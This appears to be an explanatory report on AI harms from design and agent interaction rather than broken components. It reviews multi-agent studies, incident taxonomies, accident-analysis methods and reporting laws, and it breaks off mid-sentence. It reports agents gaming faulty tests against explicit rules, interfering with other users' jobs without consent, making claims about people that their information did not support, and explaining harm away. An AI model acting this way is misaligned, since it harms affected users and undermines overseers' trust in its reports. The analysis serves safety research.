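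*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of agents on the same task. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, and all the agents ran on the same Anthropic model. The researchers tested five models.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They had two goals: to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a perfect program would have to treat 27 of them, at an average cost of

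(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The goals were therefore incompatible, and the researchers wanted to see which one the agents would sacrifice.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer can't predict how a team will behave from the model's strength or from its results on another task.

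Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. A language model read the transcripts and noted whether any agent had tested the complete program, seen that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Averaged over the models, the single agent's advantage was 24.1 points. Once the analysis allowed for these three behaviours, it fell to 3.9, so they account for

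(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 = 84%

of the gap. For the recommender they account for only 16%, and that result was not statistically significant. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so working in a team did cause the difference in outcomes. They only observed the three behaviours, however, so the 84% is weaker evidence about why.

Most of this harm comes from agents that are acceptable individually but combine badly. Agents that keep to their assigned part are following instructions, and in the ordinary sepsis teams, at least one agent noticed the harm in only about 27% of runs. An agent that noticed the harm and explained it away is closer to individual misconduct. The two goals were also at fault, since no program could have met both.

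Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, raised the sepsis detection rate by an average of 26 percentage points. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points, enough to overtake the single agent. On the recommender, the safety lead and specification together closed about two-thirds of the gap.

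### One agent for each person

The agents in those teams shared a task. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, instead gave each user a separate agent and made the agents share a limited resource. They compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone, in 77 scenarios. The results for Claude Opus 5 were:

| Shared resource | What counted as success | Coordinator | One agent per user, with messaging |
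|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | Value of merged work, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

In a fourth setting, groups ordered food or made a booking together, and one user made a special request. The coordinator honoured that request about twice as often as the teams did.

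Much of this harm also arises from interaction. Across the four models tested on joint orders, the request reached the agent that completed the order in at least 94% of cases. But messages could wait unread, and the agent had the request in view when it acted in only 47% to 67% of cases. One agent could reasonably pass on the request and the other could reasonably place the order, and the request would still be lost. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 attempts with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% honoured the request, compared with 46% in a rerun without the rule.

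For four of the five models, clinic teams whose agents could not message each other did at least as well as teams whose agents could, though the agents without messaging could still read shared patient notes. It helped more to instruct agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives, and finish the booking before ending the call. This raised Opus 5's success rate across all the clinic scenarios from about 71% to 95%.

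Other results look like individual misconduct. In the computing setting, agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, although runs with such interference usually scored higher overall. Opus 5 never did this, but in more than half of its team runs on joint orders, it made at least one claim about a person that its information did not support. Paliskara and colleagues used Claude models to judge consent and fabrication and did not check the results against human judgements.

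### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most running on one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions prohibited working around the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete.

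When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they saw any teammate's work. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence telling agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Once agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

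This is individual misconduct, because each agent broke an explicit rule. The conditions did not make cheating inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But the faulty test was a wrong requirement, and the automatic check worked as its designers intended when it accepted the code. A record that listed only the agents' violations would omit both of these triggers.

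Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings worked best before the system had accepted anything. When agents could see one cheater, 61 of 80 cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

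Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. The effect was also limited, since all 3,055 agents in the networks that moved on to a second problem followed the rule.

### What range of conclusions the figures allow

The experiments show that changing only the arrangement can make the same model do much worse. They can't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose conditions that made it likely. Srinivasan and colleagues set incompatible goals, Paliskara and colleagues made resources scarce, and Vaid put a faulty test in nearly every problem. Real deployments may have looser limits and better supervision, or more agents and less supervision.

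Incident records come from real deployments, but their shares depend on what gets reported. Suppose that a type of harm makes up a share s of the records, and that people are k times less likely to report it than other harm. Its true share is then

ks / (ks + 1 − s).

Of reported generative AI incidents, 37% involved neither a development failure nor a malicious user. The true share of such harm would be about 64% if it were three times less likely to be reported than other harm, and about 16% if it were three times more likely. The factor of three is hypothetical. Slow harms are probably under-reported, which points to the higher figure, but nobody has measured by how much. Some unknown part of the 37% involved people who broke rules, so the share of harm without any component failure could be below 16%.

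It is reasonable to conclude that harm from design and interaction is common enough to deserve its own category, but not to give a percentage or to say that either design or users cause most AI harm. If investigators could obtain the requirements for about 100 incidents drawn at random from a database, they could estimate the share to within roughly 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. That estimate would exclude unreported harm.

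## What each method records about the same incidents, and whether analysts agree

The number of design harms investigators found in 100 randomly chosen incidents would depend partly on the form they filled in, even if they had the requirements for every incident. Three cases show how much the forms differ: the hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness, the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users, and the San Antonio crash, in which a Ford in hands-free mode hit a stopped car.

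In the table, "published" marks a label that a database, an investigator or the scheme's creators issued. The other entries are new codings that apply each scheme's definitions to the known facts, and another analyst could reasonably choose differently. The AI Incident Database has also annotated the hospital algorithm under CSET's taxonomy and GMF, and its labels may differ from the ones here.

| Scheme | Hospital algorithm | GPT-4o update | San Antonio crash |
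|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Discrimination in access to health care; "maybe" an AI system | Possible psychological harm, with no identified victim | One death; a driver could override the system |
| OECD | Violation of rights; human error by the developer | Possible harm to health; human error by the developer. Published, for later lawsuits: harm from the system's "use" | Published: deaths from "use and malfunction" |
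| GMF | Distributional bias | No common label fits | Generalization failure |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Published: AI, unintentional, after deployment | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Human-AI interaction, unintentional, after deployment |
| Ezell framework | System factor: cost as a proxy goal | Published: system factor, training changes that combined badly | System factor: cruise control ignores stopped cars at high speed. Contextual factor: darkness |
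| NTSB-style finding | Choice of cost as the target; no check of scores against illness | Release despite testers' doubts; no test for sycophancy | Published: distracted, over-reliant driver; the car's inability to detect the Honda contributed |
| CAST | Developers, hospitals and doctors had no feedback on how ill the rejected patients were | Staff who approved the launch had only impressions to set against good scores | Ford relied on the driver to notice stopped cars, but its monitoring missed short glances |

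Software wrote both OECD labels from news stories, and the OECD does not treat them as its official view. The label in OECD's *NTSB Investigates Fatal Ford BlueCruise AI Crashes* (2026) covers both Ford crashes. The label in OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) covers eight lawsuits over suicides and mental health crises allegedly caused by the model's overly affirming answers, not the April 2025 update specifically. Software also generated the MIT labels on the AI Incident Database's *Incident 124* page.

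### What each record would lead people to fix

The San Antonio records suggest the widest range of remedies. A reader who saw "malfunction" would look for a broken sensor or a software bug. The label was given because the car neither braked nor steered, which is true, but the cruise control ignored the stopped Honda because Ford had designed it to do so at that speed. A GMF label of "generalization failure" might lead engineers to train the detector on more images of stopped cars at night, which could improve emergency braking but would leave the speed rule in place. MIT's labels show that a person and a machine were both involved, but they don't suggest a remedy. CSET's record the death and the driver's power to intervene, which could help a regulator decide whether such cars need attention, but not what to change about them.

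The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, "likely from the in-vehicle navigation system", which stemmed from overreliance on the automation. Someone who read only this sentence would warn drivers or redesign the screen. An investigator using CAST would ask why Ford expected drivers to make up for a limit that the manual did not mention. The NTSB notes that drivers of partly automated cars are responsible for detecting both hazards and automation failures. But when a car is designed not to respond to a stopped vehicle, no fault warning appears, and the driver can detect the hazard only by watching the road.

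For the hospital algorithm, both harm schemes record that Black patients had less access to care. That is enough to alert a regulator, but a hospital would learn only that it should look for discrimination. MIT's labels attribute the cause to the AI after deployment, so a reader would probably monitor the running system more closely. But people had chosen the prediction target before anyone used the system. The database's own summary also obscures the problem by describing the algorithm as tending to "under-predict the health care needs of Black patients", which suggests inaccurate predictions rather than the wrong target.

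The distinction matters because the remedies differ. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, developers can collect more data if the data are at fault, but they need an audit if the program's assumptions are. Obermeyer recommended that manufacturers audit for "a parity of predictions" before a product reaches patients. Such an audit would have caught this error only if it compared the scores with illness rather than cost. GMF's "distributional bias" would lead engineers to examine the data, while the other three schemes would lead them to examine the prediction target. Analysts conducting an NTSB-style investigation or a CAST analysis would also ask why hospitals had accepted that target.

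Ezell and colleagues' published coding of the GPT-4o update includes the most important technical fact, that changes which had looked beneficial separately did harm together. A developer who read it would learn to test changes in combination. The coding omits the decision to launch because the framework covers the agent's development and surroundings but not how a company weighs its testers' doubts. The software used to label the lawsuits did not classify the flattery as a malfunction, which was correct, but its output stated as fact that the model's answers had "directly contributed" to the harms, which the lawsuits only allege.

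An NTSB-style finding or a CAST analysis records the launch decision. However, both take much longer, and their results are hard to tally. An analyst who wanted to know how often companies launch against their testers' advice would have to read every report and code it again.

### Fields that could mark harm without component failure

An earlier version of CSET's taxonomy came close to marking such harm. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, annotators chose "deliberate or expected" if the system acted more or less as at least one of the parties responsible for it expected. They chose "accident" if the harm came from unexpected behaviour. A second field offered three kinds of causative factor:

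- "Specification" means that the system's behaviour did not match what its designer or operator truly intended.
- "Robustness" means that the system became unsafe because of its environment or inputs.
- "Assurance" means that nobody could adequately monitor or control it.

In an incident labelled both "expected" and "specification", the system would have done what its makers expected but not what they wanted, which describes the hospital algorithm well. The combination must be rare in the database, because annotators chose "deliberate or expected" for only 4 of 100 incidents. They labelled 72 as accidents and 24 as unclear. The "deliberate or expected" label also covers both intended harm and ordinary behaviour that did harm. In the later version, in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, annotators instead record whether someone developed or deployed the AI to do harm. They have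 no field for whether anything malfunctioned.

Together, the existing schemes have fields for most of what an analyst would need to know:

| Question | Existing fields that help | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system's behaviour contribute to harm? | CSET's link between the technology and the outcome | Little, if the reports are good |
| Did the system behave as expected? | CSETv0's "deliberate or expected" | Whether it met a written requirement |
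| Was the requirement wrong? | CSETv0's "specification"; the "undesirable proxy goal" of Ezell and colleagues | Who set the requirement |
| Did correct parts combine badly? | The OECD's box for interaction of multiple AI systems; CSET's question about AI interacting with another AI | Interactions with people or ordinary equipment |
| Could people do what the design required of them? | CSET's level of autonomy; the OECD's "overreliance" | Whether they had the time and information |

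An analyst could mark an incident as harm without component failure if the answers to the first two questions are yes and one of the last three points to a flaw. This rule would include the hospital algorithm and the agent that deleted another agent's backup, since each agent did what its owner expected. But it would miss a model that passed every test its developer had written and then did something harmful that nobody expected, which annotators would label an accident. If a maker knowingly shipped a filter that did not meet its requirements, the rule would wrongly include that too, because the maker expected the filter to miss things.

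Expectation is therefore a poor substitute for a field that records whether each component met its requirements, which none of the seven schemes has. For each component that played a part, the field should list any requirement that applied and one of four findings: met, not met, no relevant requirement, or too little evidence to tell. Investigators sometimes include this information in the text of their reports, as the NTSB did when it wrote that the jet's collision-avoidance system had worked as designed. But nobody can count these findings without reading each report in full.

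In the San Antonio crash, the cruise control met Ford's design requirement and the driver monitoring followed its five-second rule, but the driver broke the written instruction to watch the road. The emergency braking would need two entries because it performed as Ford's engineers expected but not as the manual led owners to expect. The crash as a whole would not count as harm without component failure, because the driver did not follow the instructions. The record would still show that at least two parts met inadequate requirements, which a single yes-or-no box for the whole incident would omit.

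Even companies with full access could not always fill in the field. Paeth and colleagues point out that some information would be missing even if reporting were mandatory, because logs may never have captured it or someone may have destroyed the logs. They add that nobody can observe what would have happened if the AI had behaved differently, so even the first question in the table requires judgement.

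### Several methods applied to one accident

Accident researchers have compared investigation methods in a similar way, by applying several to the same disaster. Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter did this in *Systems-based accident analysis methods* (2012) for the Mangatepopo gorge tragedy in New Zealand, in which six students and their teacher drowned on a guided gorge walk. Separate analysts independently used three methods:

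- AcciMap is a chart that links events and decisions across the levels of a system, from front-line staff up to government.
- HFACS (Human Factors Analysis and Classification System) is a taxonomy with four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences.
- STAMP asks how control of the system broke down.

All three methods treat accidents as products of a complex system, yet their results differed significantly. Some of the differences may have come from the analysts, because different people used each method. Salmon and colleagues recommended a modified AcciMap that includes a list of failure modes specific to the field. This would show how causes are connected and give people labels to count, a combination that AI incident records also lack.

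*Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2014) tested whether an older kind of model, the Swiss cheese model, can compete with newer ones. It represents a system's defences as slices of cheese whose holes are weaknesses, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Critics, including Leveson, consider it still a chain-of-events model. Its defenders reply that it describes several factors combining, often from different levels of an organisation, and that later versions do not require anyone at the front line to have made a mistake.

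The test case was a 2007 train derailment at Grayrigg in northern England that killed one passenger and seriously injured 30 people. The bars that held a set of movable rails in position had failed one after another. A local manager had offered to combine two inspections, partly because of a staff shortage and restricted track access, and then forgot to check those rails. The maintenance records wrongly showed the inspection as complete. An underlying cause was that the rail company did not fully understand how to maintain such equipment, so its staff had no clear standard for dealing with loose fasteners.

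Underwood and Waterson analysed the derailment with AcciMap, STAMP and a version of the Swiss cheese model that Australian transport investigators use. They concluded that all three took a systems approach. The findings were more concise in the Australian model and AcciMap analyses, while systems theory was clearer in the STAMP analysis. They worked from the official investigation report, which already covered front-line staff, managers and regulators. The comparison shows that an older model can be used to organise good evidence well, but not that an investigator who started with that model would have gathered the same evidence.

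STAMP's thoroughness also takes effort. Underwood and Waterson suggest that it may suit research better than everyday practice because of the "efficiency-thoroughness trade-off", which IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, describes as the balance between time spent preparing for a task and time spent doing it. An agency that investigates one major derailment may have time for a detailed control diagram, but the editors of a database with more than a thousand incidents can't draw one for each.

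Newer studies have looked more closely at reliability, which is whether a method gives the same results when people use it again. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, compared AcciMap, CAST and a more recent method called AcciNet. On one measure, how closely analysts' results matched when the same people repeated an analysis, they found no statistically significant or practically meaningful difference overall. This result gives an organisation no reason to expect its analysts to be more consistent with themselves using CAST than using the other two. But the three methods could be equally consistent or equally inconsistent, and an analyst who gets the same results twice may still disagree with a colleague.

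In a related study, *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues examine whether analysts get the right answer, judged against a reference standard. They conclude that researchers need to demonstrate the efficacy of these methods before people can use them with confidence. This is a serious gap in the evidence for methods that investigators have used on major disasters. Simpler labels are not necessarily more valid, since annotators would need to pass the same kind of test.

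### Finding what the model tells you to look for

IChemE notes that accident analysis usually rests on a predefined model, such as the domino model, the Swiss cheese model or the levels of control behind STAMP. Lundberg and colleagues (2009) summed up the danger as "what you look for is what you find". Investigators whose manual lists human errors will find human errors, and an annotator using GMF will find technical failures, because GMF has a field for those and none for a company's launch rules.

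Leveson's methods are open to the same criticism. An analyst who draws a control diagram and asks what feedback each controller lacked will nearly always find a gap, because after an accident it is easy to name information that would have helped. In the GPT-4o update, an analyst can find one for every controller. Some of these gaps mattered more than others, but the diagram does not rank them.

One reply is that nobody can investigate without a model, since people who don't state one still assume something about what causes accidents, often that somebody was careless. If the model is explicit, critics can at least see which questions the investigators asked. These are good reasons to have a model, but they don't justify relying on only one.

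Investigators can also use two models that are likely to miss different things. If one analysis of San Antonio starts with the driver, another starts with Ford's design decisions, and both identify the driver monitoring, that finding probably doesn't depend on the choice of model. The check is weaker if both analyses draw on the same incomplete report.

A method should also let analysts rule out causes. The NTSB does this routinely. For example, the Washington analysis that Homendy gave to Congress rules out fatigue and unusual air pressure that could have caused altimeter errors. AI taxonomies usually let annotators record causes, but not the ones they considered and rejected, so a later reader can't tell whether an empty field means a cause was absent or nobody looked for it.

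The most convincing way to test a diagnosis is to change the supposed cause and see whether the harm shrinks. Changing the hospital algorithm's cost target removed most of the disparity, which is strong evidence for the researchers' diagnosis, whichever accident model they had in mind. Such tests are easy to run on past data but much harder to run on a fatal crash or a company's safety culture.

### Where to stop tracing causes

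Investigators can always ask why once more. If every cause has three causes of its own, an investigator who goes back five steps will have

3^5 = 243

of them at the last step alone. The San Antonio driver looked at a screen, the monitoring system allowed it, Ford set the rules for the system, and no federal standard required stricter ones. An investigator who stops at the first step will blame the driver. One who keeps going may end up with a cause so general that nobody in particular can do anything about it.

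Tracing causes too far back can also be unfair. Underwood and Waterson mention the criticism that people who apply the Swiss cheese model too rigidly may attribute an accident entirely to senior managers and overlook what people on the front line did. In San Antonio, that would mean ignoring a driver who had a clear view of the stopped car for about 12 seconds.

A practical rule is to stop at causes that some identifiable organisation could change to prevent similar harm. For the hospital algorithm, these include the choice of target, which the manufacturer could change, and how hospitals test such products before buying them. Unequal spending on health care also belongs in the record because it explains why cost was a bad target, although the manufacturer could not have removed that inequality.

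This rule works less well when an organisation investigates itself. A company may decide that it cannot change a cause when doing so would only be expensive. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update cover tests, testers and launch rules in detail, but not whether competition made the company hurry. An outsider would have asked about competition, though it may have played no part.

Different investigators can therefore reasonably stop at different points, as long as they say where they stopped and why. The evidence may have run out, the next cause may have been outside their authority, or they may have found an adequate remedy. Ezell and colleagues similarly observe that a badly designed reward can count as part of the AI system or part of its task, and they advise analysts to choose whichever category best helps them find a fix. Different categories also suggest fixes for different people to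 make. After an attack through a malicious web page, for example, the developer could filter what the agent reads, and whoever deploys the agent could block it from visiting such sites.

For a database, the bigger problem is that investigators stop at different depths in different cases. If they trace car crashes back to the regulator but chatbot incidents only to the model, regulators will seem to cause more car crashes than chatbot incidents. Reporting on the same levels in every case would reduce this distortion. The Australian model that Underwood and Waterson used has five levels, the lower three for individual and local matters and the upper two for organisational ones. An AI incident form could have one line each for the component, its requirement, the organisation and the regulator. Investigators could then record "not investigated" for the regulator separately from "no contribution".

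### Whether annotators agree

Few AI taxonomies have a published measure of agreement between analysts. The kappa of 0.84 for compound AI systems and the alpha of 0.67 for incidents involving children are hard to compare because the two teams used different categories and procedures, and the first worked from documented root causes while the second relied mainly on news coverage.

According to the AI Incident Database, two CSET annotators classify each incident independently, their colleagues review the results, and a random selection gets a further check. The same page includes the caveat that "mistakes do happen" but gives no agreement score. Paeth and colleagues write that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. Intangible harm is particularly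 hard to classify because it is often unclear whether it occurred or was only possible.

Pittaras and McGregor, who created GMF, used annotators with doctoral-level expertise for their first batch of incidents. They report no agreement score for that batch, though they proposed that later versions meet minimum levels of agreement before researchers rely on them. Experts may well choose better labels than volunteers, but if two experts consult the same earlier labels, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

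A new category for harm without component failure would need especially careful testing, because it may be uncommon. Suppose that it truly applies to 15% of incidents. Two annotators each recognise it 80% of the time and wrongly apply it to 10% of the other incidents, and they make their mistakes independently. Each will then use the label for

0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 20.5%

of incidents, and about four in ten of those labels will be wrong. The two annotators will agree on about 80% of incidents, which sounds respectable. But they would agree on about 67% by chance, so

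κ = (0.80 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67) ≈ 0.4.

The count would be too high by more than a third, even though each annotator labeled most cases correctly. A database that adds the category should therefore publish kappa as well as percentage agreement. It should also have someone with access to the requirements check a sample of the labels, because the annotators may share a misunderstanding.

### How permitted tolerances became an "instrument failure"

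Annotators are most likely to share a misunderstanding when they all rely on the same news coverage. In early 2026, the NTSB held a public meeting on the midair collision over Washington. An NPR story on the meeting, Michigan Public's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington D.C*, reported that investigators had found "an instrument failure in the Army helicopter" that probably made its pilots think they were 100 ft lower than they were.

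The NTSB had traced the 100-ft error to permitted tolerances that added up, not to a broken altimeter. Homendy also told Congress that the Army had maintained the helicopter properly and that its records showed no unresolved defects that contributed to the accident.

Most of the story is accurate. Its headline mentions systemic failures, and the text explains how close the helicopter route came to the jets and describes the warnings that the FAA had ignored. Some equipment had not worked, including the ADS-B transponder that should have broadcast the helicopter's position. Michigan Public correctly adds that a working transponder would not have prevented the collision, because the jet could not receive the signal. The mistake is only two words long, but an editor filling in a field for technical causes might well copy them.

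If a similar story described an AI system, the editor could reasonably choose "direct cause", which covers malfunctions, on the OECD's form, or enter a "known" technical failure under GMF. Two editors would probably agree on the classification. Someone using the record to prevent another accident would then replace the instruments, but new ones that met the same specification could be just as far off. The record would not show that the route had been too close to the jets' path for instruments with those tolerances.

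The coverage of San Antonio has a similar problem. One trade report, *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, says the emergency braking "failed to respond" to the stopped car. That is correct in everyday English, since the car did not brake, but a person or program assigning labels could easily take "failed" to mean that something had broken. The OECD's "malfunction" label may have come about this way.

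News stories sometimes explain the design problem. A Nature report that the AI Incident Database lists for the hospital algorithm explains how the cost target produced the bias. Researchers had already published the mechanism, so reporters only had to describe it. After a crash, reporters often have to write before investigators have finished their analysis.

Editors could guard against such mistakes by quoting a reporter's description of a failure instead of turning it into a label, and by returning to the record when an official report appears. GMF already lets reviewers raise or lower the confidence of a label as they learn more. For the Washington collision, the final report came only a few weeks after the news story. For San Antonio, the NTSB's findings came about two years after the crash, and most AI incidents never get an official report.

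## Who must report these harms and who could investigate them

Official reports on AI incidents are rare, partly because investigators have to learn of a harm before they can investigate it. Some companies have a legal duty to report harms, but a manufacturer whose product met its requirements could reasonably question whether it has anything to report. Five reporting duties in the EU and the US differ on whether they cover such cases.

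| Duty | What triggers a report | Deadline | Must something have malfunctioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | An "incident or malfunctioning" of a high-risk AI system leads to serious harm | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Unclear |
| California's SB 53 | One of four kinds of "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No, but few harms qualify |
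| New York's RAISE Act | The same four kinds | 72 hours | No, but few harms qualify |
| US medical-device rules | A device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury | Usually 30 days for manufacturers | No |
| US order on automated driving | A serious crash happens with the automation in use | 5 days | No |

### The EU's "incident or malfunctioning"

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, companies that provide high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding who qualifies for public services. A serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental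 rights.

The word "or" suggests that an incident need not be a malfunction, but the Act defines neither term. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an incident as a "not planned/programmed deviation in the characteristics of performance". It describes a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or to meet the performance stated in the system's technical documentation. The Commission advises against drawing a strict line between the two. Its examples of both are misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour.

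The hospital algorithm would fall outside this definition, since its developers planned for it to predict cost and its accuracy never dropped. Yet several of the Commission's examples of reportable incidents closely resemble it, and the systems in them could be doing exactly what their developers specified. In one, a system that rations electricity uses a stand-in for household income and repeatedly cuts off poor areas. In another, a system ranks water-pipe repairs by a variable that correlates with the ethnicity of each neighbourhood. In a third, a system rejects loan applicants because of their postcodes.

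A manufacturer's lawyer would cite the definition to argue against reporting, while a regulator would cite the examples to argue for it. The regulator would have the better argument, because the Commission says the reporting duty is meant to give early warning of harmful patterns, and a system with the wrong target harms people in a more regular pattern than a random fault does.

It is also unclear whether the guidance covers harm from an unworkable human role. It covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes harm from "unexpected errors by the system-users", so coverage depends largely on which errors a provider should have expected. Research shows that people supervise automation badly, so a provider could hardly call a supervisor's lapse of attention unexpected. The Commission also includes a case in which a system wrongly rates a patient as low risk and a doctor then misses a condition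 that would otherwise have been easy to find.

Other laws cover some of the harms that Article 73 might miss. EU infrastructure and cybersecurity rules are based on harm to essential services, whatever the technical cause, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025). EU medical-device law defines an incident more broadly than the draft guidance does, including inadequate information from the manufacturer and user errors caused by a device's ergonomics. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of rights violations, and it does not apply to AI built into cars or aircraft.

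The unclear wording therefore matters most for harm to fundamental rights, in areas such as hiring, education and public benefits. The Commission would limit reports of such harm to significant interference "on a large scale". An algorithm that ranks millions of patients would probably qualify, but a biased tool at one small employer might not.

A company must also know about a harm before it can report it. Reporting deadlines run from the day the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. A manufacturer that never compares its risk scores with patients' illnesses may never become aware of the harm.

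### When the EU duties apply

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73 of the EU AI Act. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

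The postponement does not cover Article 73, which belongs to a different chapter. On a literal reading, the reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but no system yet legally counts as high-risk, so no provider has to report anything under it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission had not published its final guidance as of July 2026. The delay gives the Commission time to state in the guidance that a system can cause a serious incident while performing as specified.

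Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Regulators have begun to test the rules on real cases. Euronews reported on the first in October 2026 (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). By late November, the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). One incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future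 ones may not be.

### California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, which are the models that take the most computing power to train. Sidhu and colleagues set out California's four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
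- A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

None of these requires a malfunction, and the last does not require harm. But the first, third and fourth describe a breach of security or control, while harm without component failure often happens with the system fully under control. The second could cover such harm only if it were very large, because California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition also lists the kinds of behaviour that count, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

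OpenAI would not have had to report the flattering GPT-4o update under this law, since the model had not escaped anyone's control and neither of the company's accounts of the update identified a victim. The hospital algorithm would not have had to be reported either, because it was not a frontier model and its harm built up over years instead of in one incident.

An earlier version of New York's law set thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version adopts California's definition instead. The law takes effect in January 2027.

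California also asks developers for little information. They must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and say whether it involved their internal use of the model. This is reasonable for a quick alert, but an official would have to ask for more information to find out whether the system's requirements were wrong.

### Two older US duties that do not depend on a fault

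US rules require a medical device manufacturer to report a death or serious injury if its device was or may have been a factor. The rules list the ways a device can be a factor: failure, malfunction, improper or inadequate design, manufacture, labelling and user error. The manufacturer of an infusion pump must therefore report such a death or injury even if the pump met its specification or a nurse pressed the wrong button.

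The same rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or to perform as intended, and those specifications include every claim on the label. Ford's emergency braking performed as the engineers expected but not as the owner's manual suggested, and whether it malfunctioned is disputed. If the device rules covered cars and treated the manual as labelling, this would count as a malfunction.

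Manufacturers also tell the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), what they concluded about the cause. The FDA's list of codes has separate entries for component failure and device design, so an analyst can count the two separately, which none of the main AI schemes allows. However, the count's accuracy depends on the manufacturers' conclusions, and a company facing lawsuits may be reluctant to choose "design".

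The road-safety regulator NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes regardless of whether the car, the driver or a third party was to blame. Under the version of its standing order that took effect in June 2025, the requirement applies if driver assistance was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if the automation switched itself off a second before the crash. For partly automated cars, the crash must also have killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

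Both fatal BlueCruise crashes met this test, regardless of what the drivers had been doing. NHTSA loosened the order in 2025, so the need for towing alone no longer triggers a report for a partly automated car. Manufacturers can also report only the crashes they hear about, and Ford learned of both fatal crashes weeks after they happened.

NHTSA's approach suits crashes because they are sudden and fairly rare, and few of them involve automation by coincidence. It would not transfer easily to chatbots. Suppose that a chatbot has 500 million weekly users and that two in every 1,000 of them die each year from any cause. Then about

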